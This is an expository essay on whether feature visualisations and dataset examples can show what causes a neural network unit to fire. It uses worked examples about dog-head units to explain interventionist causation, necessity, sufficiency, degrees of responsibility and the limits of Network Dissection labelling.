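# Whether feature visualisations and dataset examples can establish what causes a neural unit to fire

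## Units, activations and the images used to explain them

Researchers use two kinds of picture, feature visualisations and dataset examples, to explain individual units of an artificial neural network. A network that classifies photographs passes each one through a series of layers, each containing many units. Each unit calculates a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives, and researchers say that the unit fires when its activation is high. A dataset example is an existing photograph that makes a unit fire strongly. A feature visualisation is an artificial image that a program has adjusted step by step until it also makes the unit fire strongly. Someone then looks at the pictures and gives the unit a name, such as "curve detector" or "dog head detector".

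Suppose the nine photographs that most activate a unit, out of about a million, all show dogs' heads. The unit may detect whole heads, or it may depend on only the eyes, the snout or the fur, which also appear in all nine. Olah raised this doubt in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, about unit 409 in layer 4b. That unit fires for dogs' heads, but it could be detecting snouts, or a fur texture that occurs only on heads. Photographs of dogs with their eyes shut could test some of these explanations, since the activation should drop if a unit depends on eyes but change little if it depends on fur.

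Dog units are a common case because of the training data. Most of the networks in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, roughly a hundred of which are kinds of dog. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained on these classes develops many units for dog-related features, including heads.

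### From pixels to an activation

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers. In the network studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), the grid is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The first layer calculates its outputs from these numbers, and each later layer calculates its outputs from those of the layer before.

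A typical unit performs two operations. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. Then it replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one alone, an operation known as ReLU (rectified linear unit). In symbols:

a = max(0, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the incoming numbers, w₁ to wₙ the weights, b the bias and a the activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. An earlier unit's firing pushes this unit's activation up if the weight between them is positive and down if it is negative.

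In an invented example, a unit receives 0.8 from an earlier unit that fires on eyes, 0.5 from one that fires on snouts and 0.4 from one that fires on car wheels. With weights of 1, 2 and −1.5 and a bias of −0.3, the sum is 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the unit outputs 0.9. Without the snout, the sum falls to −0.1 and the unit outputs zero.

Units in real networks have many inputs, and beyond the first layer those inputs are the outputs of other units. Olah and colleagues traced dog-head units in InceptionV1, an image classifier that much of this research uses, back to earlier units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Each step is simple arithmetic, but the chain from pixels to a late unit is so long that nobody can work out the unit's behaviour from the formula. It is easier to treat the whole chain as one function, f, which takes an image x and returns a number f(x), and to ask which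 images make that number large.

### Channels, activation maps and receptive fields

Most layers of an image classifier are convolutional. A convolutional layer has small blocks of weights, called filters, and applies each one at many positions across its input. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels and applied every two pixels. The outputs of one filter make up a channel, and arranging them by position gives a grid called the channel's activation map.

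Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a program that displays a network's activation maps live while a person moves objects in front of a webcam. The fifth convolutional layer of their network has 256 channels, each with a map of 13 by 13 numbers. Each map keeps the layout of the image, so a response to something at the upper left of the image appears at the upper left of the map. One channel, conv5_2, responds most strongly to dog faces, which appear in all nine of the images that activate it most.

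A map of 169 numbers has to become a single number before anyone can rank images by it. The usual way is to take the average over all positions:

f(x) = (sum of all entries in the map) ÷ (number of entries)

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses "unit" in this sense, for a channel of a convolutional neural network (CNN) averaged over its positions. In a layer without positions, such as the final layers of many classifiers, a unit is a single neuron. Averaging discards where in the map the responses occurred and how they were spread. A map of 169 positions with the value 13 at thirteen of them and zero elsewhere has the same average as a map with the value 1 everywhere, though the first might come from one small dog and the second from a texture covering the whole picture. Zeiler and Fergus instead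 ranked single entries of the map, which favours a strong response at one spot.

Each entry in an activation map depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, an entry in the first layer has a receptive field of 7 by 7 pixels. The network then keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 block of entries. Neighbouring entries lie two pixels apart, so each block draws on 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 pixels in each direction. The values it keeps lie four pixels apart, so a further filter covering 3 by 3 of them would draw on 11 + 4 + 4 = 19 pixels in each direction. Receptive fields keep growing through the later layers, where a unit could have an entire dog's head in its receptive field but depend only on the snout.

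Terms vary from paper to paper. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and other writers call a channel a feature map. "Feature" is the most confusing term, because it can mean either something the network computes or something in the image. "Input feature" always means a property of the image that people can name and change, such as a visible pair of eyes.

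### How researchers choose dataset examples

The search for preferred images began with animals. In the 1950s, as Nguyen and colleagues recount, the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. An experimenter can run a whole dataset through an artificial network, record a unit's exact activation f(x) for each image, and keep the few images with the highest values. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) described this as one simple way to characterise a unit, and noted that it leaves open how many images to keep.

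It has become customary to show nine dataset examples for each unit. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations of each channel they illustrated, using ImageNet validation images, which the network had not been trained on. They printed only the patch of each image that corresponded to the activation, next to a reconstruction of the structures in the patch that had contributed to it. For one channel in the fourth layer, all nine patches show dog faces.

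Other researchers make these choices differently. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, also used the validation images but ranked them by average activation over the map. Zimmermann and colleagues searched a random half of the training set, 599,552 images. They reserved the twenty images that activated a unit most as test questions for human participants, and showed participants examples from the next places in the ranking, nine at a time. Each set of nine was about one in 67,000 of the images searched.

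Researchers do the same with networks that process text, using sentences in place of photographs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model whose final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. For each neuron studied, they sorted each collection's sentences by activation, and annotators read the top ten and noted any pattern they shared in subject, wording or length. Researchers still study individual neurons in much newer language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace a model's computations through them.

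### How a program makes a feature visualisation

Yosinski and colleagues call methods that need a collection of images dataset-centric, and methods that need only the trained network network-centric. Feature visualisation belongs to the second group. It too goes back to Erhan and colleagues, who remarked that nothing obliges the search for a strongly activating input to stay within an existing dataset. Their name for the alternative was activation maximisation. In its general form the task is to find

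x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

The symbol x stands for any possible image, that is, any setting of all the pixel values, and f(x) is the unit's activation for that image. R(x) is a penalty that is large when the image has some unwanted property. The researcher chooses λ (lambda), a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts against the activation. "Argmax" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest, and x* denotes that image.

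A unit in the first layer shows what the penalty does. Before the ReLU, its output is w·x + b, the weighted sum of the pixels plus the bias. Doubling every pixel value of an image whose weighted sum is positive doubles that sum, so there is no best image without a limit on pixel values. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) penalised the sum of the squared pixel values, ‖x‖². The best image then maximises w·x + b − λ‖x‖², whose gradient, w − 2λx, is zero at x* = w/(2λ). The visualisation is therefore a picture of the unit's weights, and a larger λ makes it fainter. Erhan and colleagues held ‖x‖ fixed instead, and for the first layer they also got an image proportional to the weights.

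Deeper units have no such formula, so a program has to search. It starts from an image of random noise and works out, for each of the numbers that make up the image, how much the activation would change if that number rose slightly. The list of all these rates of change is the gradient, ∂f/∂x. The program then shifts every number a little in the direction that raises f(x) − λR(x), and repeats:

x ← x + ε(∂f/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x)

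The small number ε (epsilon) is the step size. Each step might make a pixel a little brighter or a little greener, as an introductory essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems describes it. The method uses the same calculus as training a network, but changes the image instead of the weights. The search can end on a local peak, where no small change to the image raises the activation even though a different image would raise it further. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation.

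Without further constraints, the climb tends to end in fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but contains nothing people recognise. Much of the work since 2009 has gone into preventing this. One remedy is to make R measure the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that speckled images score badly. Yosinski and colleagues dropped the explicit penalty and altered the image itself after each step, for instance by blurring it or slightly shrinking all pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues describe a stronger constraint, in which the image is generated by a second network trained to produce realistic pictures from a list of 4,096 numbers. The program adjusts the list instead of the pixels, so it can only reach images that the second network can produce.

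Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the best-known method in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They optimised most of their images for a whole channel, so a stronger response at any position in the map counted. Their program took 2,560 steps per image. At every step it randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, so that a pattern which activated the unit only in one exact alignment gained little. The program adjusted the strengths of coarse and fine wave patterns across the image rather than individual pixels, with the colours recoded to remove the correlations between them. Borowski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues later used this method in their experiments with human participants. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes the basic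 gradient step in nearly the same form as in 2009.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also gave a reason to prefer an optimised image to a set of photographs. They wrote that optimisation separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely correlates with the causes.

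## What it means for an input feature to cause a unit to fire

Whether an image can separate causes from correlates depends on what a cause is. Many scientists and statisticians start from the idea of manipulation, which is roughly that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way will change E, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. By this definition, visible eyes cause a unit to fire if changing only whether the eyes are visible changes the unit's activation. A correlate is a feature that tends to appear when the unit fires but does not affect its activation.

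A barometer is the usual example of a correlate. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the weather, so the reading predicts storms, but moving the needle does not prevent them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable to a value, as distinct from observing that value. A storm is more likely when a low reading is observed, but do(reading = low) does not change the chance of a storm. A dog in a photograph plays the same role as air pressure. It makes eyes, snout and fur appear together, so each of them predicts the others and also predicts the firing of any unit that depends on one of them.

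For Pearl, intervening on a variable "in the right way" means replacing the mechanism that normally sets it and leaving every other mechanism alone. The philosopher James Woodward gives four conditions, restated here for an edit that removes a dog's eyes from a photograph. The edit alone must determine whether the eyes are visible. It must affect the activation only through the eyes. The choice of which photographs to edit must not depend on anything else that affects the activation. Finally, the other causes of the activation, such as the snout and the fur, must stay as they were.

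A researcher can easily keep the choice of photographs fair by running the same photograph through the network before and after the edit. It is harder to ensure that the edit affects the unit only by changing the feature being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this problem to the placebo effect, where a drug may do nothing, yet patients recover because someone gave them a pill. Similarly, a grey square pasted over the eyes could change the unit's firing because the unit responds to the square's sharp edges.

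If the edit meets the conditions, the effect of the eyes is a difference between two activations:

effect of eyes = f(image with eyes) − f(same image without eyes)

A feature's effect on a unit depends on the background, meaning everything else in the image. Removing the eyes may change the unit's firing when the rest of the head is visible but make no difference when it isn't.

In one respect, causal questions are unusually easy to answer for an artificial network. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, write a network as a causal model with one equation per layer and no randomness, so anyone who has the weights can calculate exactly how strongly a unit responds to a photograph with and without a feature. Researchers can repeat this comparison as often as needed, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

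Animals and people are harder, because something outside the image may influence their behaviour. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines "visual cause" to cover such cases. In its example, a hidden condition puts a vertical bar into an image and separately makes a behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar in the image makes the behaviour more likely directly. The two bars predict the behaviour equally well, but only drawing or erasing a horizontal bar changes how likely the behaviour is. In general, Chalupka and colleagues group together all images that would produce the behaviour with the same probability if someone showed them to the subject. The visual cause is the group to which an image belongs.

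An artificial unit with fixed weights has no hidden influences, so under this definition the groups are the sets of images that give the same activation. The complete cause of the firing is then that the image is one of those on which the unit fires, which is correct but explains nothing. A useful explanation has to describe those images by features that people recognise, such as eyes, but a network has no input labelled "eyes".

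### Which change counts as removing the eyes

Chalupka and colleagues say that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. Changing the dog's eyes therefore requires changing pixels, which can be done in many ways. An editor could close the dog's eyelids, paint fur over the eyes, blur them or cover them with grey. Each edit results in a definite activation, but the activations may differ. Zimmermann and colleagues chose to cover parts of photographs with squares of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, let the researcher specify a rule for replacing the hidden pixels, such as using a fixed colour or the pixels of another image.

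Medicine ran into the same difficulty with cholesterol. As *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts, researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol. Higher total cholesterol increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. The total includes LDL cholesterol, which contributes to plaque in the arteries, and HDL cholesterol, which helps to clear LDL away. A diet could raise the total by raising either one, with opposite effects on the heart. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) uses Spirtes and Scheines's term "ambiguous intervention" for a change in the total that does not specify how its components change.

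"Removing the eyes" is ambiguous if a unit depends on only some features of eyes. Closing the eyelids hides the pupils and the bright reflections in them. Sunglasses also hide these, but put two dark round shapes in about the same place. If the activation falls when the eyelids close but stays high with sunglasses on, the results are consistent because they come from different changes to the image.

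Total cholesterol is the sum of its components, so nobody can set the total and every component independently. Likewise, if "the whole head" includes the eyes, no image can show a whole head without eyes, so it makes no sense to ask what effect the eyes have on the unit while the whole head stays fixed. The question can be answered if the feature held fixed is one that can remain when the eyes are removed, such as the head's outline.

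### Five units that agree on 98 per cent of images

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 images and only two features matter. E is 1 if an image shows eyes and 0 if not, and H is 1 if it shows the outline of a head and 0 if not. Eyes and head outlines nearly always occur together. The table gives the number of images with each combination and the activations of five possible units. One unit depends only on the eyes and another only on the outline. E·H fires only if both are present, max(E,H) fires if at least one is present, and (E+H)/2 increases by 0.5 for each feature present.

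| Image shows | Number of images | E | H | E·H | max(E,H) | (E+H)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes and head outline | 480 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head outline only | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eyes only | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five units have the same activation on 980 of the 1,000 images. The correlation between the two features confirms how closely they go together. Eyes appear in 0.485 of the images, outlines in 0.495 and both in 0.48, so the correlation is

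(0.48 − 0.485 × 0.495) ÷ √(0.485 × 0.515 × 0.495 × 0.505) ≈ 0.96

Only the twenty mixed images can distinguish the units, and both kinds are needed. A head outline without eyes gives zero for both E and E·H, so only eyes without an outline can distinguish a unit that depends on eyes alone from one that needs both features. A researcher who can edit images doesn't need to search for these rare photographs, because removing the eyes from any of the 480 common ones creates a mixed image.

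Unit H does not depend on eyes, so adding or removing them while leaving the outline alone does not change its activation. Yet with the same numbers, its average activation is 480/485, or 0.99, on images with eyes and 15/515, or 0.03, on images without them. Someone who only compared photographs might mistakenly attribute this difference of 0.96 to the eyes.

This mistake can enter a calculation unnoticed. Some methods score a feature's relevance by "dropping" other features, which means averaging over the values those features might have had. Suppose an image shows eyes and the researcher drops the head outline. Averaging only over images that have eyes gives unit H an expected activation of 0.99. The average over all images is 0.495, so the eyes seem to double the activation. If the researcher instead draws the outline's value from all 1,000 images, whether or not they show eyes, the expected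 activation remains 0.495 and the eyes are scored as having no effect. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for drawing from all images, because dropping a feature is an intervention. They point out that the theoretical justification of SHAP, a software package for scoring features, relies on averaging only over images that share the features being kept. A drawback of their method is that about half of the combinations it averages over have eyes but no outline, while only five images in the dataset do.

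### One image, images in general, and what is necessary or sufficient

"Why did the unit fire on this photograph?" and "What makes the unit fire?" are different questions. The answer to the first is what philosophers call a token or actual cause, as when Jones's smoking caused Jones's lung cancer. The answer to the second is a type cause, as when smoking causes cancer. To answer the first, a researcher compares the photograph with altered versions of itself. To answer the second, the researcher needs to know the effect of a change across many backgrounds, and that effect may vary. It may even be negative, so that a feature's presence lowers the activation and its absence helps the unit to fire. Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence.

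In the constructed example, the effect of eyes on E·H is 1 if the outline is present and 0 if it isn't. For max(E,H) it is 0 if the outline is present and 1 if it isn't. For (E+H)/2 it is always 0.5. The outline is present in 495 of the 1,000 images and absent in 505. If someone switches the eyes on and off in every image, leaves the outlines as they are and averages the effects, the averages are therefore 0.495 for E·H, 0.505 for max(E,H) and 0.5 for (E+H)/2. These are almost equal, although the three units work in quite different ways. An average effect shows that a feature matters, but it may not show the conditions under which it matters.

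Necessity and sufficiency capture some of those conditions. Kelly and Chockler define both for the class that a network assigns to an image. A set of pixels is sufficient if the class stays the same when the researcher masks everything else. It is necessary if the class changes when the researcher masks only those pixels. Both definitions also require the set to be minimal, so that no smaller part of it meets the same condition. The definitions apply to a unit if "the class stays the same" becomes "the unit still fires".

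In an image that shows both features, eyes are necessary but not sufficient for E·H to fire, and sufficient but not necessary for max(E,H). They are both necessary and sufficient for the unit E, and neither for the unit H. For the unit (E+H)/2, the answer depends on how high an activation counts as firing. If the threshold is 0.75, eyes are necessary but not sufficient. If it is 0.25, they are sufficient but not necessary. Real activations vary continuously, so any claim that a feature is necessary for firing depends on a threshold, even if it is unstated.

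Sufficiency is also weaker than it sounds, because it holds only for a particular mask. Even when a few pixels are enough for a class, uncovering more of the same photograph can change the class. Kelly and Chockler found this with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. In a photograph of a ladybird, they isolated a set of pixels that was enough for the class "ladybug". Uncovering at most twenty more pixels changed the class to "adolescent newt", although the network classified the complete photograph as a ladybug. In another case, a small patch of a photograph was enough for "washbasin", but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image.

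These results concern the network's final answer, but an internal unit with negative weights could behave the same way. If a pair of dog's eyes on a grey background makes a unit fire, the eyes are sufficient on that background. The same eyes in a complete face might not make it fire, because another part of the face could lower the unit's activation.

### Conjunction and overdetermination

With E·H, removing either the eyes or the outline lowers the activation from 1 to 0. Each feature is therefore a cause by the interventionist definition, with an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2 although the activation is only 1, so they are not shares of the activation. Because the activation is a product, no fraction of it comes from the eyes alone, just as no fraction of a rectangle's area comes from its width alone.

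Overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough without the other, is more awkward for the definition. If an image shows both the eyes and the outline, the unit max(E,H) has an activation of 1, and removing either feature alone leaves it at 1. If a cause is something whose removal alone changes the result, neither feature is a cause, even though the unit wouldn't fire without at least one of them.

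Geneticists face a similar problem when one group of genes takes over after another fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the remedy as combining interventions. The geneticist keeps the backup genes inactive, then switches the main ones on and off to see whether the trait changes. For a dog unit, this means removing the head outline and then testing whether the eyes make the unit fire.

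Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this remedy into a number. They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the feature in question. If the smallest such number is k, the feature's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). If no set of changes would make the outcome depend on it, the degree is zero. For the eyes in max(E,H), starting from an image with both features, the calculation goes as follows:

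- max(1,1) = 1, so the unit fires.
- max(0,1) = 1, so removing the eyes alone changes nothing, and k cannot be 0.
- max(1,0) = 1, so with the outline removed the eyes still make the unit fire.
- max(0,0) = 0, so with the outline removed, removing the eyes stops the unit from firing. One other change was enough, and k = 1.

The eyes therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1/(1+1) = 1/2. The same calculation gives the outline 1/2. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the idea with an election. If a candidate wins by eleven votes to none, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is six to five, every vote for the winner is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

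Degrees of responsibility aren't shares either, so they don't have to add up to one. The two halves in max(E,H) do, but with E·H each feature has a degree of 1, because removing either stops the firing and k is 0. The more backup a feature has, the lower its degree. If eyes, snout and ears were all present and each was enough to make a unit fire, each would have a degree of 1/3.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) handles overdetermination with a stricter definition, which allows the test to hold other features only at their actual values. With the outline held in place, removing the eyes doesn't stop max(E,H) from firing, so the eyes alone are not a cause. The eyes and outline together are a cause, and the eyes are part of it. The paper notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense, and Kelly and Chockler, who adopt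 the stricter definition, count a part of a cause as a cause. The choice of definition here affects what we call a cause, but not what the unit will do after any given edit.

A disagreement over scores could cause more confusion. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) defines a "degree of sufficient responsibility" for each pixel, equal to one divided by the number of pixels in the smallest sufficient set that contains it. If eyes and outline take the place of pixels, the eyes alone are a sufficient set for max(E,H), so their score is 1. The smallest sufficient set for E·H contains both features, so the score there is 1/2. The two scores rank the units in opposite orders:

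| Unit, with both features present | Eyes necessary? | Eyes sufficient? | Responsibility of eyes | Sufficient responsibility of eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| H | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| E·H | yes | no | 1 | 1/2 |
| max(E,H) | no | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

The reversal occurs because the two methods start from different images. Chockler and Halpern start from the complete image and count what must be removed before the eyes become critical, whereas the score for pixels starts from a fully masked image and counts what must be revealed. If a report doesn't specify the starting image, "the eyes are half responsible" could therefore describe a unit that fires only when both features are present or one that fires when either is present. Reporting the activation for all four combinations of the two features, present or absent, avoids this ambiguity.

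### Upstream and downstream

A feature of an image can act on a unit through several routes, each passing through earlier units, and the effects can cancel. In a hypothetical network, a dog's eyes raise the activation of an earlier eye unit by 0.8, and this unit connects to the dog unit with a weight of 1. The eyes also raise the activation of an earlier cat-face unit by 0.4, and this unit connects to the dog unit with a weight of −2. The two contributions are 0.8 and −0.8, so removing the eyes has no net effect on the dog unit. Philosophers would say that the eyes are not a total cause of the dog unit's activation, though they contribute to it along each route. Removing the eyes while holding the cat-face unit fixed would reveal the positive contribution.

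Testing what a unit affects requires a different experiment from testing what causes it to fire. Arora and colleagues tested the effects of a single neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using fifty questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They multiplied the neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2 and measured the probabilities the model assigned to the capital, the state and the original city as answers. In most of the examples, changing this one neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state (from Austin to Texas, for the Dallas question).

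That is good evidence about the neuron's effects, but it doesn't show what makes the neuron fire, because the experimenters set the activation themselves instead of letting the text determine it. In Pearl's terms, intervening on a variable cuts it off from its own causes. The neuron has one label based on when it fires and another based on its apparent effect. An automatic method that looked for descriptions that predict a neuron's firing labelled this one as responding to the word "is" in references to state capitals. Arora and colleagues put it in a group that they named "say a capital", after its apparent role in producing the answer. Similarly, raising a dog-head unit's activation by hand might lead a classifier to answer "Irish setter" without showing whether eyes, fur or a head outline normally drives the unit.

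### Whether "eyes" is the right category

Every claim that eyes or heads cause a unit to fire is open to the objection that these are human categories, and training gives a network no reason to divide images up as people do. Kelly and Chockler cite the point that models use whatever features reduce their error, whether or not people can understand them. If nothing in the network corresponds to eyes, it may seem wrong to say that eyes cause a unit to fire.

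Chalupka and colleagues define a feature as any function of the pixels. Under the interventionist definition, a causal claim about a feature is a claim about what happens to the activation when that feature changes. This does not require the network to contain anything that corresponds to eyes. If someone specifies an edit, such as painting fur of the surrounding colour over both eyes, the activation either changes or it doesn't. The answer would be just as definite for a feature that has no name in any language.

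The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that a unit detects one specific feature. Suppose that a unit responds to any pair of dark round spots. Painting over a dog's eyes lowers its activation, so the eyes do cause it to fire on photographs of dogs. The name "eye detector" would still be wrong, since two buttons on a coat would have the same effect. To expose the error, an experiment would have to change something other than eyes, for example by adding buttons.

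Whether a human category suits a particular unit is therefore an empirical question. Hesse and colleagues define a concept as a family of input patterns that share a common effect on a neuron. By that standard, "eyes" suits a unit if brown and blue eyes, seen from the front or the side, all affect it in much the same way. If only eyes seen from the front raise its activation, the category is too broad and needs splitting, as total cholesterol did.

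Some categories are too vague to test as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the claim that being a raven causes a bird to be black. Nobody has a clear idea of what it would mean to change a raven into a lizard or a kitten, so some theorists would replace the claim with one about the genes and biochemical pathways behind the colour, which an experimenter could alter. The claim "The unit fires because the animal is a dog" is similarly vague until someone specifies what would replace the dog in the picture. Claims about the dog's eyes, its fur or the outline of its head are easier to make precise.

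## Where a unit responds and what it responds to

Before editing a feature, a researcher needs some idea of which feature to edit, and a heatmap often suggests one. A heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks parts of a photograph. If it glows over a dog's eyes, it is tempting to conclude that the unit responds to eyes. That conclusion could mean any of three things:

- **Position:** the activation map is high at the place where the eyes are.
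- **Region:** changing the pixels at that place changes the activation.
- **Property:** a particular feature of those pixels makes the difference, such as their shape, texture or colour, or the fact that they show eyes.

Localisation means finding the position where a unit responds. Attribution assigns each part of the input a share of responsibility for an activation, so it concerns the region of the input. Heatmaps can display either result, and the two kinds look alike. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem, in which papers use words such as "feature" and "mechanism" for different quantities, making their results hard to compare.

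The position of a bright spot in an activation map does not identify the image region the unit responds to, because each entry in the map depends on a receptive field that may be much larger than the spot. Even if the region is known, the property the unit responds to remains uncertain, because the same pixels have many properties. A dog's eyes, for example, are also dark round spots.

### The glowing spot and the pixels behind it

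A program has to enlarge an activation map, often from 13 by 13 entries or fewer, to lay it over a photograph. Enlarging the map makes it look more detailed than it is. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that it also treats each entry as though it depended only on the matching spot in the image. They studied ProtoPNet and its descendants, which classify a photograph by comparing its parts with learned prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay, and draw a box around the best match. In most of the networks that earlier papers had used for this, each entry draws on the entire image, and the lowest average for any network was about 70 per cent.

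Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside the box could matter. For each test photograph of a bird, they found the prototype that matched best and drew a box around the highest tenth of its enlarged map. They then used an algorithm to make small changes, over 40 steps, to only the pixels outside the box, to weaken the match as much as possible.

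In ProtoPNet, the peak activation fell by 23.7 per cent on average. The box also moved, and the old and new boxes shared only 76 per cent of the area they covered together. The drop in activation was much smaller in other networks, at 3.4 per cent in TesNet, a related design that measures similarity differently, and 7.0 per cent in a version of ProtoPNet built on a network with smaller receptive fields. Because the algorithm searched for the most damaging changes, these figures show how much the surroundings can affect the match, not how much they usually do. They still show that the box is not the only part of the image that matters.

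### Naming a unit by overlap

The best-known way to turn positions into names is Network Dissection, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people or programs have labelled the pixels with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels. One on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

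1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of all map entries, across all images, exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in values between entries by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
5. Compare the mask with the pixels labelled with each concept.

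The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) ÷ (pixels in either)

The program adds up each count over the relevant images before dividing. An IoU of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. Zhou, Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, they keep the one with the highest IoU. This threshold is low, because two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when they share about 8 per cent of their area.

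An invented example shows how the label can go wrong. A dog's head fills a square of 96 by 96 pixels (9,216 in total), and each eye fills a square of 16 by 16, so the two eyes cover 512 pixels. A unit depends only on the eyes. Neighbouring entries in its map are 16 pixels apart, and several of them have the eyes in their receptive fields, so the enlarged mask is a block of 64 by 64 pixels (4,096 in total) that covers both eyes and lies inside the head.

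- For "eyes", the intersection is 512 and the union is 4,096, so the IoU is 512 ÷ 4,096 = 0.125.
- For "head", the intersection is 4,096 and the union is 9,216, so the IoU is 4,096 ÷ 9,216 ≈ 0.44.

Both scores pass the threshold, but the unit is labelled "head" because that score is higher. Yet removing all of the head except the eyes would not change the unit's activation. If the mask covers the eyes and stays inside the head, "eyes" scores higher only when the mask has fewer than √(512 × 9,216) ≈ 2,172 pixels, the area of a square about 47 pixels wide. The label therefore depends partly on how coarse the map is.

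IoU is still a reasonable measure of overlap. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a description of a unit. IoU was one of only five that passed two basic checks, which test whether the score drops when the description becomes too narrow or too broad. In their example, a unit fires on the pets in a set of six animal pictures. Recall, the share of firing pictures that fit the description, gives "animal" a perfect score. Precision, the share of fitting pictures on which the unit fires, gives "dog" a perfect score. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient. In the earlier dog example, IoU is correctly higher for the head than for the eyes because the mask matches the head better, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that the head causes the unit to fire.

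Two labels for a unit can also name different properties even when it is clear where in the image the unit responds. Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared labels from Network Dissection, their automatic method, with descriptions written by people. For one unit in a network trained to recognise places, people wrote "windows", whereas Network Dissection gave the texture "chequered". A grid of window panes fits both descriptions. To choose between them, someone would need images that fit only one, such as a chequered tablecloth or a window with a single pane.

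### Longer labels

A single word may be too simple to describe what a unit does. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try, so their program uses beam search. It starts with single concepts, extends the ten best formulas by one concept at each step, and keeps the ten best results. In their illustration, "water OR river" has an IoU of 0.15, and adding "AND NOT blue" raises it to 0.16.

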